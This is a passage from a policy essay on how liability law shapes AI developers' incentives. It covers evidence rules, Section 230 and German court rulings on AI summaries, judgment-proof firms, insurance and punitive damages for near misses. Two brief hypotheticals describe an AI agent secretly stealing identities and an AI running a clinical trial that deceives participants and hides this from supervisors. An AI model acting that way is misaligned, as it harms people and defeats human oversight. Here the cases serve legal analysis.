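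Records may be especially valuable to firms that supply models to others. Under the directive, a component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product, or from instructions the product's manufacturer gave it. To prove this, a model developer would need to show what its model received and returned. If the developer's system was defective and a nurse's mistake also contributed to the harm, the developer still owes the patient full compensation. It would then need the records to recover a share from the hospital under national law.

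American federal courts already let each side demand the other's relevant documents before trial. If a company loses electronic records it should have kept, a judge can tell the jury to assume they were unfavorable to the company, but only if the company intended to deprive the other side of them. The rule punishes companies for hiding records but does little to make them create any.

### Defects that nobody could have found

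The directive excuses a developer if general scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, so a developer cannot use this defence just because it failed to look. If the developer can still update the software, this test applies for as long as the product remains under its control.

This defence could favour developers of opaque systems. The developer of a readable rule-based system would struggle to argue that nobody could have found a bad rule. The developer of a large neural network might argue that no existing method could have revealed why it gave one patient the wrong dose. A court could answer that ordinary testing would have revealed the wrong doses, whatever their cause. If courts take that view, the defence will protect developers only from liability for rare failures that testing would probably miss. Improvements in testing and interpretability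 would then narrow the defence for every developer, including those that do not use the new methods.

### Using a later fix as evidence

Medical device makers seem to have delayed redesigns because they feared that plaintiffs would use the new designs as evidence against them. In the United States, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence gives them some protection by stopping plaintiffs from using a fix made after an injury as evidence of negligence or a defect.

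The rule that keeps later fixes out of evidence has gaps. A plaintiff can use a fix to prove that a safer design was feasible, if the developer disputes that. The rule also covers only changes made after the injury. If a developer releases a verifiable version in March and a customer still using the old version is injured in June, the rule does not exclude evidence of the March release. State courts also follow their own rules, and California's have allowed plaintiffs to use later fixes in strict product liability cases since *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974).

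A developer can reduce the risk by moving all its customers to the new version at once, which is easier with a hosted AI model than with an implant. In Europe, a better product does not by itself make the old one defective, but courts must consider recalls and other safety interventions.

### Can it pay not to know?

A developer controls which records it keeps and how hard it looks for faults. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a dosing system has a hidden fault that will do $5 million of harm. A test that would find the fault costs $200,000, and the repair costs $1 million.

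Under strict liability, a developer that does not test expects to pay $1 million in damages. If it tests, it expects to pay $400,000, which is $200,000 for the test plus a 20 percent chance of a $1 million repair. It therefore tests, as Shavell's 1992 analysis would predict.

A negligence rule can have the opposite effect if courts ask only whether the developer responded reasonably to what it knew. A developer that never tests knows of no fault, so it pays nothing and saves $400,000. If courts also treat the failure to test as careless, a developer that skips the test again expects to pay $1 million, and testing becomes worthwhile.

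The temptation is greater where liability depends on the defendant's state of mind. American public figures who sue for defamation must prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, warn that developers might respond by not investigating what their models output or why. If a company pays people to correct a model's false statements, the model will probably improve, but the corrections could show that the company knew about the problem. Even under a negligence standard, Henderson and his colleagues expect some developers to spend money on warnings instead of accuracy.

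A victim can make it harder for a company to claim ignorance by telling it about a falsehood. In *Large Libel Models?*, Volokh tentatively argues that a company might meet the state-of-mind test if it received notice of a specific false statement and refused to act. Starbuck says he alerted Google publicly in December 2023 and February 2024, and wrote to its legal department in July and August 2025. The statements he is suing over date from August 14, 2025 or later. But notice helps only after someone has discovered the falsehood, and receiving it gives a developer no reason to look for others.

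Henderson and colleagues would replace the state-of-mind requirement for AI-generated speech with a test of whether the developer used standard practices to reduce false statements. Developers that did would have a safe harbour. They would no longer benefit from ignorance, but the rule could also tie them to whatever practices were standard.

### Does safety documentation reduce liability?

*Catastrophic Liability* argues that thorough safety documentation lowers the legal exposure of responsible developers. Its closest evidence comes from nuclear security, where researchers who worked with judges, lawyers and insurers concluded that well-documented governance could significantly reduce liability and improve access to insurance. It also argues that requiring makers of aviation software to document their work throughout a program's life has reduced uncertainty about liability without stifling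 innovation.

These examples are weaker evidence for AI than they might seem. The nuclear research reports what professionals expected and does not compare the outcomes of lawsuits against firms with good and bad records. Also, most AI developers can still gain much by keeping no records, but nuclear operators and aircraft makers cannot, because they need a regulator's approval.

Voluntary AI standards can also help either side in court. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat owner liable for not carrying a working radio receiver, although most tugs did not carry one. The paper concludes that voluntary AI standards may already carry legal weight, because courts look at reasonable practice as well as common practice. A developer that documents its compliance with such a standard gains a defence, but if it adopts the standard and then falls short, the plaintiff can use the standard as a benchmark.

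Documentation probably reduces what a careful developer pays in each case, but it may also help lawyers find more cases. For medical devices, public injury reports led to more mass lawsuits, while hidden ones did not. Those were reports of harm, though, and records of careful testing may affect juries differently. No one seems to have measured the combined effect of smaller payments and more cases for AI.

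### Quoting a source or writing a new sentence

Retrieval-grounded systems raise a separate question about whose words they display. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a federal appeals court applied this rule to the short extracts Google displays under its search results.

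The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT* argues that Section 230 immunity does not cover new accusations composed by an AI program. Someone who assembled a false accusation from words on different web pages would still be responsible for it, and Volokh thinks the same applies to an AI company. Otherwise the victim would have nobody to sue, because the accusation has no other author. But he accepts that the immunity may still cover accurate summaries of existing material.

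Henderson and colleagues think a system that only quotes is the most likely to be immune, because it resembles a search engine. But a quotation can still mislead. Asked what to do when someone has a seizure, Google once answered by quoting a medical page's list of things not to do. Henderson and colleagues think a court might refuse immunity in such a case, because the harm came from how Google presented the words. Systems that paraphrase what they retrieve are harder to classify, because they may add claims that aren't in their sources.

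Section 230 therefore gives developers a reason to build systems that quote, which are also the easiest for a reader to check, but not a reason to quote good sources. A developer whose system reproduces dangerous advice word for word may be immune, while one that trains its model to avoid such advice may lose its immunity. Quoting more can also weaken a developer's defence against copyright claims, which Section 230 does not cover. An airline whose chatbot quotes the airline's own policy gains no immunity by quoting, because the airline wrote the policy.

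For systems that paraphrase, the outcome of a case may depend on the stored sources. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, an article by one of Starbuck's lawyers, argues that immunity should fail if the plaintiff proves that the false information did not exist anywhere before the chatbot published it. That is hard to prove about a model trained on much of the internet, but much easier if the system stored the five passages it used, because anyone can read them. The same passages would protect a developer whose system had summarised them accurately.

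A German case shows how links can fail to protect a developer. Google's AI Overview, which summarises search results, described two publishers as involved in fraud and subscription traps. The pages it linked to contained no such claims. Google argued that users could check the links, but a Munich court held in May 2026 that the answer was complete in itself and gave users no reason to check it (Becker and Hill, 2026, *German Court holds search engine operator liable for "AI Overview"*). The court treated the overview as Google's own statement and granted an injunction, even though the disputed text no longer appeared. Google has indicated that it will appeal.

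In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) explains that German law makes an ordinary search engine liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The Munich court refused to apply this protection to AI summaries, because people can use the internet without them. Courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have reached similar results under different laws, and the Hamm case may go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

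| Design | Section 230 | Munich court's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quotations with links | Probably immune, unless the presentation changes their meaning | An ordinary search result, so liable only after notice |
| Summary of retrieved sources | Disputed, with a stronger case if the summary is accurate | The developer's own statement if it adds new claims |
| Answer without retrieval | Probably not immune | Probably the developer's own statement |

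American law is moving in a similar direction, though less clearly. In 2023, senators proposed excluding generative AI from Section 230, but the bill lapsed. Google did not rely on Section 230 when it asked the Delaware court to dismiss Starbuck's case. In *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), a federal court considered advertisements made with Meta's own AI tools. The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter think platforms may lose their immunity for such advertisements if other courts follow the decision.

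Immunity may also save a developer less money than it used to. In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that Meta could not immediately appeal a decision denying it immunity under Section 230. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, warns that online services will now face long and costly lawsuits before they can get such cases dismissed. A developer whose system only quotes could therefore be immune and still spend years paying lawyers to prove it, as DuPont did.

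## Would liability slow AI research or move it elsewhere?

A firm that faces a higher H can avoid changing its designs by holding products back, leaving the country that made the rule, or letting a company with little money do the risky work. All three weaken the incentive to develop verifiable AI, though leaving a country is harder than it may seem.

### Keeping models inside the company

During mass lawsuits, medical device makers became about 40 percent less likely to apply to sell a new device, but they did not file fewer patents. An AI developer could likewise finish a model and use it only for its own work, so that few outsiders would have reason to sue.

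The developer would lose sales but could continue its research. At least 73 percent of one leading lab's spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to its 2026 accounts, cited in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026).

Withholding an AI model might even speed up research. The lab in Gan's model uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research (making AI more powerful), 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. Its computing power doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of the computing power used for it. The lab takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. If it stopped serving customers and used their share for capability research, it would take less than 15 months by the same formulas. A real lab would gain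 less, because customers help pay for the computers. But a rule that discourages only the release of opaque systems could leave research on them unaffected, and outsiders would have less chance to check them.

### Moving to another country

Suppose a developer earns $200 million a year in a country where a new liability rule will cost it $30 million a year. Moving its laboratory abroad would not reduce that cost, because the people it injures would still live in the country where it sells. It could avoid the cost only by leaving that market and giving up the $200 million. Courts in the European Union usually apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, and many American courts give weight to the place of injury. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the new product liability directive also lets an injured person claim against the importer or the manufacturer's representative in Europe.

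A ban on research applies where the research takes place, so a laboratory can escape it by moving. The threat of relocation is therefore a better argument against bans than against liability.

Weil accepts in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts may struggle to collect damages from a foreign developer with few assets in the country where the injury happened. He suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments. He concedes in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) that such a treaty between the United States and China may not be feasible.

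Data-protection law offers the closest evidence of how AI firms respond to rules based on where their customers are. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, covers companies anywhere that offer services to people in the EU. When Italy's data-protection authority objected to ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI withdrew it from the country for about four weeks, then returned with an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU almost four months later than in the United States and Britain, after the Irish regulator raised questions. In 2024, Meta excluded European companies from the licence for its Llama 3.2 models that process images. So firms sometimes keep a product out of a large market, but OpenAI and Google did so only briefly.

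The GDPR also seems to have changed AI research. Frey and colleagues found that AI patent applicants with more exposure to EU markets moved toward methods that need less data. According to the blog post *How Has GDPR Affected AI Innovation?*, applicants based in the EU increased data-saving patents by 1.6 percentage points and reduced data-intensive ones by 1.5 points. But total AI patenting in the EU appears to have fallen, and established companies became more dominant. The Bay Area Council's *International Research Shows Strict Rules Hinder AI Innovation*, a business group's summary of another study, reports that GDPR countries had 10.8 percent fewer AI patents than expected from their earlier gap with other countries.

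The direction of research changed, and its rate in Europe probably fell. These results do not show whether the missing research moved abroad or stopped. But a firm with European customers had to comply wherever it was based, so moving would have gained it little. Factors other than regulation also hold Europe back. The think tank Bruegel (2026) doubts that the EU's current plan to loosen its AI rules will do much to close the gap with the American technology market.

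Liability may affect the rate of research less than the GDPR does. The GDPR imposes paperwork and restricts the use of data before anyone has been harmed, while a liability rule costs a developer little if its systems injure few people.

### Firms that cannot pay

In an example from *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), a party with only $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one.

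Suppose a start-up's opaque dosing system has a 10 percent chance of doing $20 million of harm. A verifiable design would cost $400,000 and cut the chance to 4 percent, which would prevent $1.2 million of expected harm. But under strict liability, if the start-up has only $2 million, the design would lower its own expected payment by just $120,000, so it would keep the opaque system. It would switch only if it had more than about $6.7 million.

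Negligence works better here. If courts require the verifiable design, a firm that adopts it owes nothing, even when an accident happens. The start-up then compares the $400,000 with a 10 percent chance of losing everything, and switches if it has more than $4 million. Shavell finds that this pattern holds generally, because taking proper care ends liability under negligence but only makes it less likely under strict liability. Neither rule has much effect on a firm with almost no assets.

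Large companies can exploit small firms' limited ability to pay by handing them risky work. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small firm that two of its former employees owned and ran. Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, recount that the US Environmental Protection Agency later fined the firm $3.8 million for its pollution, but the firm never paid, because it was worth $32.

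Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) argued that the incentive to hand dangerous work to small firms is especially strong when illness appears many years after exposure, since a small firm may have closed by then. They studied how small firms entered the US economy between 1967 and 1980. In a later book chapter, *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, they linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered risky industries.

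This shift does not necessarily cancel the benefits of liability. Alberini and Austin studied state laws on cleaning up toxic sites. The number of states with strict liability rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 in 1995. States with worse spills were more likely to adopt it, so a simple comparison makes strict liability look useless or harmful. After accounting for this, they found that strict liability made spills less serious, although some of the riskier work seemed to have moved to smaller firms. Another version of their paper, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, adds that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown.

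The best evidence on subsidiaries comes from *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), in which the Supreme Court made it harder to hold a parent company liable for an insolvent subsidiary's cleanup costs. Some regional courts had already taken this view, so the ruling changed the law only in the other regions. Akey and Appel's *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021) compared plants in the two groups of regions using difference-in-differences and found that toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 percent where parents gained protection.

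Output did not rise, so higher production does not explain the increase in pollution. The plants made 15 to 17 percent fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes, such as modifying equipment, according to the working-paper version (Akey and Appel, 2020). Changes to operating practices, such as better record keeping, continued as before. So when parent companies had less to lose, plants cut back on the changes that most resemble integrated changes in AI. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries close to insolvency, as Shavell's theory predicts.

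The Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries* reports a larger figure, with toxic emissions 39 percent higher for each added layer of companies. But this is a correlation, and firms with dirtier plants may have had more reason to add layers.

### Start-ups, subsidiaries and open models

An AI developer could try to limit its liability by putting its riskiest products into a subsidiary, or by selling access to its model and leaving the risky uses to start-ups. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped to design, would address this by letting victims claim against the developer when nobody closer to the harm is responsible. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly steals strangers' identities. The developer would be liable if neither the user nor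 a firm that adapted the model intended the theft or could have foreseen it. Developers might respond by refusing to supply whole industries, as DuPont did with implants.

Liability is harder to apply to open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that make up the trained model so that anyone can run or modify it. Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold the original developer liable when someone uses a modified version to do harm. But a volunteer project has little money, and a foreign laboratory that gives its model away may have no local revenue for a court to seize, so liability would probably influence these developers least. It might persuade wealthy developers to stop publishing their models, which would also make it harder for outside researchers to look inside them.

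### Damages for near misses

Some harms would be too large for any company to pay for. In Lawfare, Van der Merwe and colleagues give this as one reason tort law should play a subsidiary role in governing advanced AI. To address this, Weil proposes charging developers for catastrophes that could have happened, through punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss.

He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, deceives people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 people, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. If a jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $2 billion. Each participant would then receive a further $20 million.

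American law would have to change to allow this. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is 200 times the compensation. Weil points out that state courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but they cannot remove a constitutional limit.

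The award also depends on a probability that nobody can estimate well. A jury that put the chance at 0.02 percent would award $200 million, and one that put it at 2 percent would award $20 billion. Weil replies that regulators need a similar estimate to decide how strict to be, and have to make it before seeing how the system fails. That is a fair reply to people who prefer regulation, but the jury's estimate would still be unreliable.

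The proposal also works only if near misses are common. To charge developers for the full risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, courts would have to collect, on average, a total of $1 trillion from the near misses that occur for every catastrophe. With 1,000 near misses, damages would be $1 billion each, which a large developer could pay, but with only 10 they would be $100 billion each, and the judgment-proof problem would return. Weil acknowledges this limit and adds that the cheapest way to prevent small accidents may do little to prevent disasters.

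Such a rule might favor verifiable designs. If logs and access controls proved that the trial system could only send recruitment emails, a jury would have less reason to believe it could have caused a catastrophe. But the logs could also reveal near misses that would otherwise go unnoticed, so developers might prefer not to keep logs.

### When insurance helps

Compulsory insurance could correct the start-up's incentives. If the start-up had to insure against the full $20 million of harm, a fair premium would be $2 million for the opaque system and $800,000 for the verifiable one. Spending $400,000 on the verifiable design would then save it $1.2 million in premiums. But the start-up would not buy this insurance voluntarily, because most of the premium would cover harm it could never have paid for itself.

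The saving also depends on whether the insurer can tell the two designs apart. If it charges the same premium for both, the start-up saves nothing by switching. Shavell notes that insurers can easily check whether a firm has installed a safety device, but may struggle to judge how well a nuclear plant trains its operators. A formal proof or an auditable log is more like the safety device, so insurance may favour verifiable designs because they are easier to check, whether or not they are safer.

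Compulsory insurance can also keep firms with few assets out of worthwhile activities, as Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. Even with the better design, the premium would take 40 percent of the start-up's $2 million.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm overall. Trout works for a company that insures AI. Because insured clients take less care (moral hazard), insurance reduces harm only if insurers do enough to compensate. They can inspect a firm, set conditions, charge riskier clients more or fund safety research. But insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, and encouraged clients to meet requirements superficially or hide information.

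Trout expects insurers to improve safety less for ordinary product accidents, where unsafe firms already lose customers, and more for rare catastrophes, which overconfident founders may ignore. He recommends requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes through one specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. That insurer would have a strong reason to pay for safety research that all its members could use. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it owned alone, since the risk would then stay within the company. He thinks a broad requirement with low coverage limits would be worse.

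Some ordinary insurers have been moving to exclude harm from AI, and others to cover it. Since January 2026, Verisk, a company that drafts standard policies for American insurers, has offered wording that excludes harm from generative AI. An exclusion leaves a wealthy developer with the whole risk, which preserves its incentive to reduce it, but a start-up without cover can't pay a large judgment and so has less incentive. Some insurers at Lloyd's of London have sold policies since 2025 that pay for losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did at the start. To sell such a policy, an insurer has to measure how often the tool is right, and buyers need that kind of measurement to reward more reliable systems.

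### When rules for deployers make AI less safe

Putting all the responsibility on deployers can reduce safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general system and a deployer that adapts it. The developer makes the system safe up to some level, and the deployer can then raise that level. They share the revenue, which grows with the final level of safety.

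In the simplest version of the model, a firm's cost is proportional to the square of the safety it adds. Suppose the cost equals that square, each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, and the firms split the revenue equally, although in the full model they bargain over the split. The outcomes under four sets of rules are as follows.

| Minimum safety level | Safety added by developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
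|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.6 for the deployer | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| 2.5 for the deployer | 0.26 | 2.5 | 4.93 | 0 |
| 1.1 for the developer and 2.2 for the deployer | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.19 | 3.19 |

Without rules, each firm adds one unit of safety, for a total of two. A minimum of 1.6 for the deployer makes the product less safe, even though the product already exceeds that level. The developer can now add nothing, knowing that the deployer must still reach 1.6, and it saves more than it loses in revenue. In this example, any minimum between 1.5 and 2 has that effect. A lower minimum changes nothing, and a higher one makes the product safer.

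Laufer and colleagues find that the problem arises in a wide range of cases, as long as the developer would have invested in safety without the rule and the deployer would have made a profit. Suitable minimums for both firms can leave both better off, as in the last row, because each can count on the other to meet its minimum.

The model is about minimum standards, but a negligence rule for deployers could work in a similar way. If a hospital escapes liability by reaching a fixed level of safety, an AI developer may rely on the hospital to reach that level with filters and staff checks. Under strict liability, the hospital would still gain from safety beyond that level, and would pay more for a better AI model if it could recognise one. Weak rules for deployers are therefore most likely to backfire where buyers cannot check the quality of the AI models they buy.

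### Would liability crush small innovators?

Kevin Frazier, a researcher in AI law, argues in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) that judges lack the technical knowledge to shape AI through lawsuits. He also worries about state legislation, which made up most of the more than 1,000 AI bills then pending. Large laboratories have the staff to follow dozens of different laws, but smaller ones may not. Frazier fears "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of safer systems. He wants Congress to set uniform rules.

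Weil replies that strict liability sets no compliance rules that could differ between states. Wherever it operates, a developer has to make its system safe enough to be worth the cost of the injuries it causes. Courts also do not have to decide what counts as careful AI development. This largely answers the complaint about paperwork, but courts still have to decide what caused an injury, and litigating that can be expensive even for a defendant that wins, as DuPont found.

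AEI's *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* predicts that these costs will concentrate AI in a few dominant companies. In hazardous industries, however, large firms handed risky work to small ones, which seems to suggest the opposite. Both effects are possible because legal fees and audits burden small firms more, but small firms also escape the part of any large judgment that they cannot pay. A rule with high fixed costs and modest damages would favour large developers, while one with low fixed costs and very large damages could favour small ones.

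In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball (2025) points out that Covid vaccines, SpaceX launches, mobile-phone towers and social media all had legal protection from liability, and that software has mostly escaped it. He fears that lawsuits could end software's dynamism. But cars and medical devices also improved a great deal while their makers faced lawsuits, so Ball's examples don't show that protection was necessary.

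Ball thinks courts will erode the present position. He suggests protecting developers that meet a regulator's standards or the industry's best practices. He also imagines AI systems negotiating contracts that divide the risk between a developer and each business customer. A developer might take on much of the risk for a florist and very little for a hospital. Such contracts could reward verifiable designs, which would help both sides understand what they were agreeing to.

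One of Ball's readers objected that the hardest cases involve people who never signed a contract. Ball proposes that the contracts provide for injured bystanders, but the bystanders would have no part in negotiating them. Weil considers harm to such people the strongest reason for liability. Customers can stop buying from a developer whose product harms them, but a non-customer whose identity an AI agent steals has no such leverage.

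Weil also argues that liability holds back an innovation only when the innovation's expected harm begins to rival its benefits. That assumes developers receive most of the benefits, which is often untrue of new technology. He would address this with grants, tax credits and prizes for research that benefits everyone, rather than a hidden subsidy that lets developers avoid paying for harm they cause.

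### Is slower research always a loss?

If liability did slow capability research, safety researchers would have more time before each new level of capability arrived. Gan models a tradeoff between this benefit and two drawbacks. Society would spend longer at each dangerous level of capability, and customers would wait longer for better AI systems.

If the lab halved the share of its computing power that goes to capability research, it would finish after about 22 months instead of 18, by Gan's formulas. It would work at about 71 percent of its former speed, but its growing stock of computers would shorten the delay.

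In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent if capability research runs at full speed. Moving some computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers it to 51 percent. The best plan tested that also slows capability research lowers it by less than one more percentage point. In a milder scenario, where the chance starts at 25 percent, moving the same resources lowers it to 14 percent, and slowing capability research again lowers it by less than one more point. These percentages depend on assumptions about the danger, but they suggest that extra safety research reduces the risk far more than extra time does.

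That result depends on how the lab divides its computing power. In the model, once capability research takes more than about 64 percent, it is cheaper to free computing power for safety research by cutting capability research than by cutting services to customers. The lab whose accounts Gan cites may be above that level. Gan also assumes that a regulator directs the freed computing power into safety research. A liability rule does not do this, so developers would make that shift only if they expected safety research to save them money.

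Slower progress on opaque systems could help verifiable designs in another way. The further opaque systems pull ahead, the higher H has to be before research on verifiable ones begins. If liability slowed opaque systems down, a given rule would stay strong enough to start that research for longer. The benefit would be smaller for retrieval-grounded systems because they depend on the same language models, so they would improve more slowly too.
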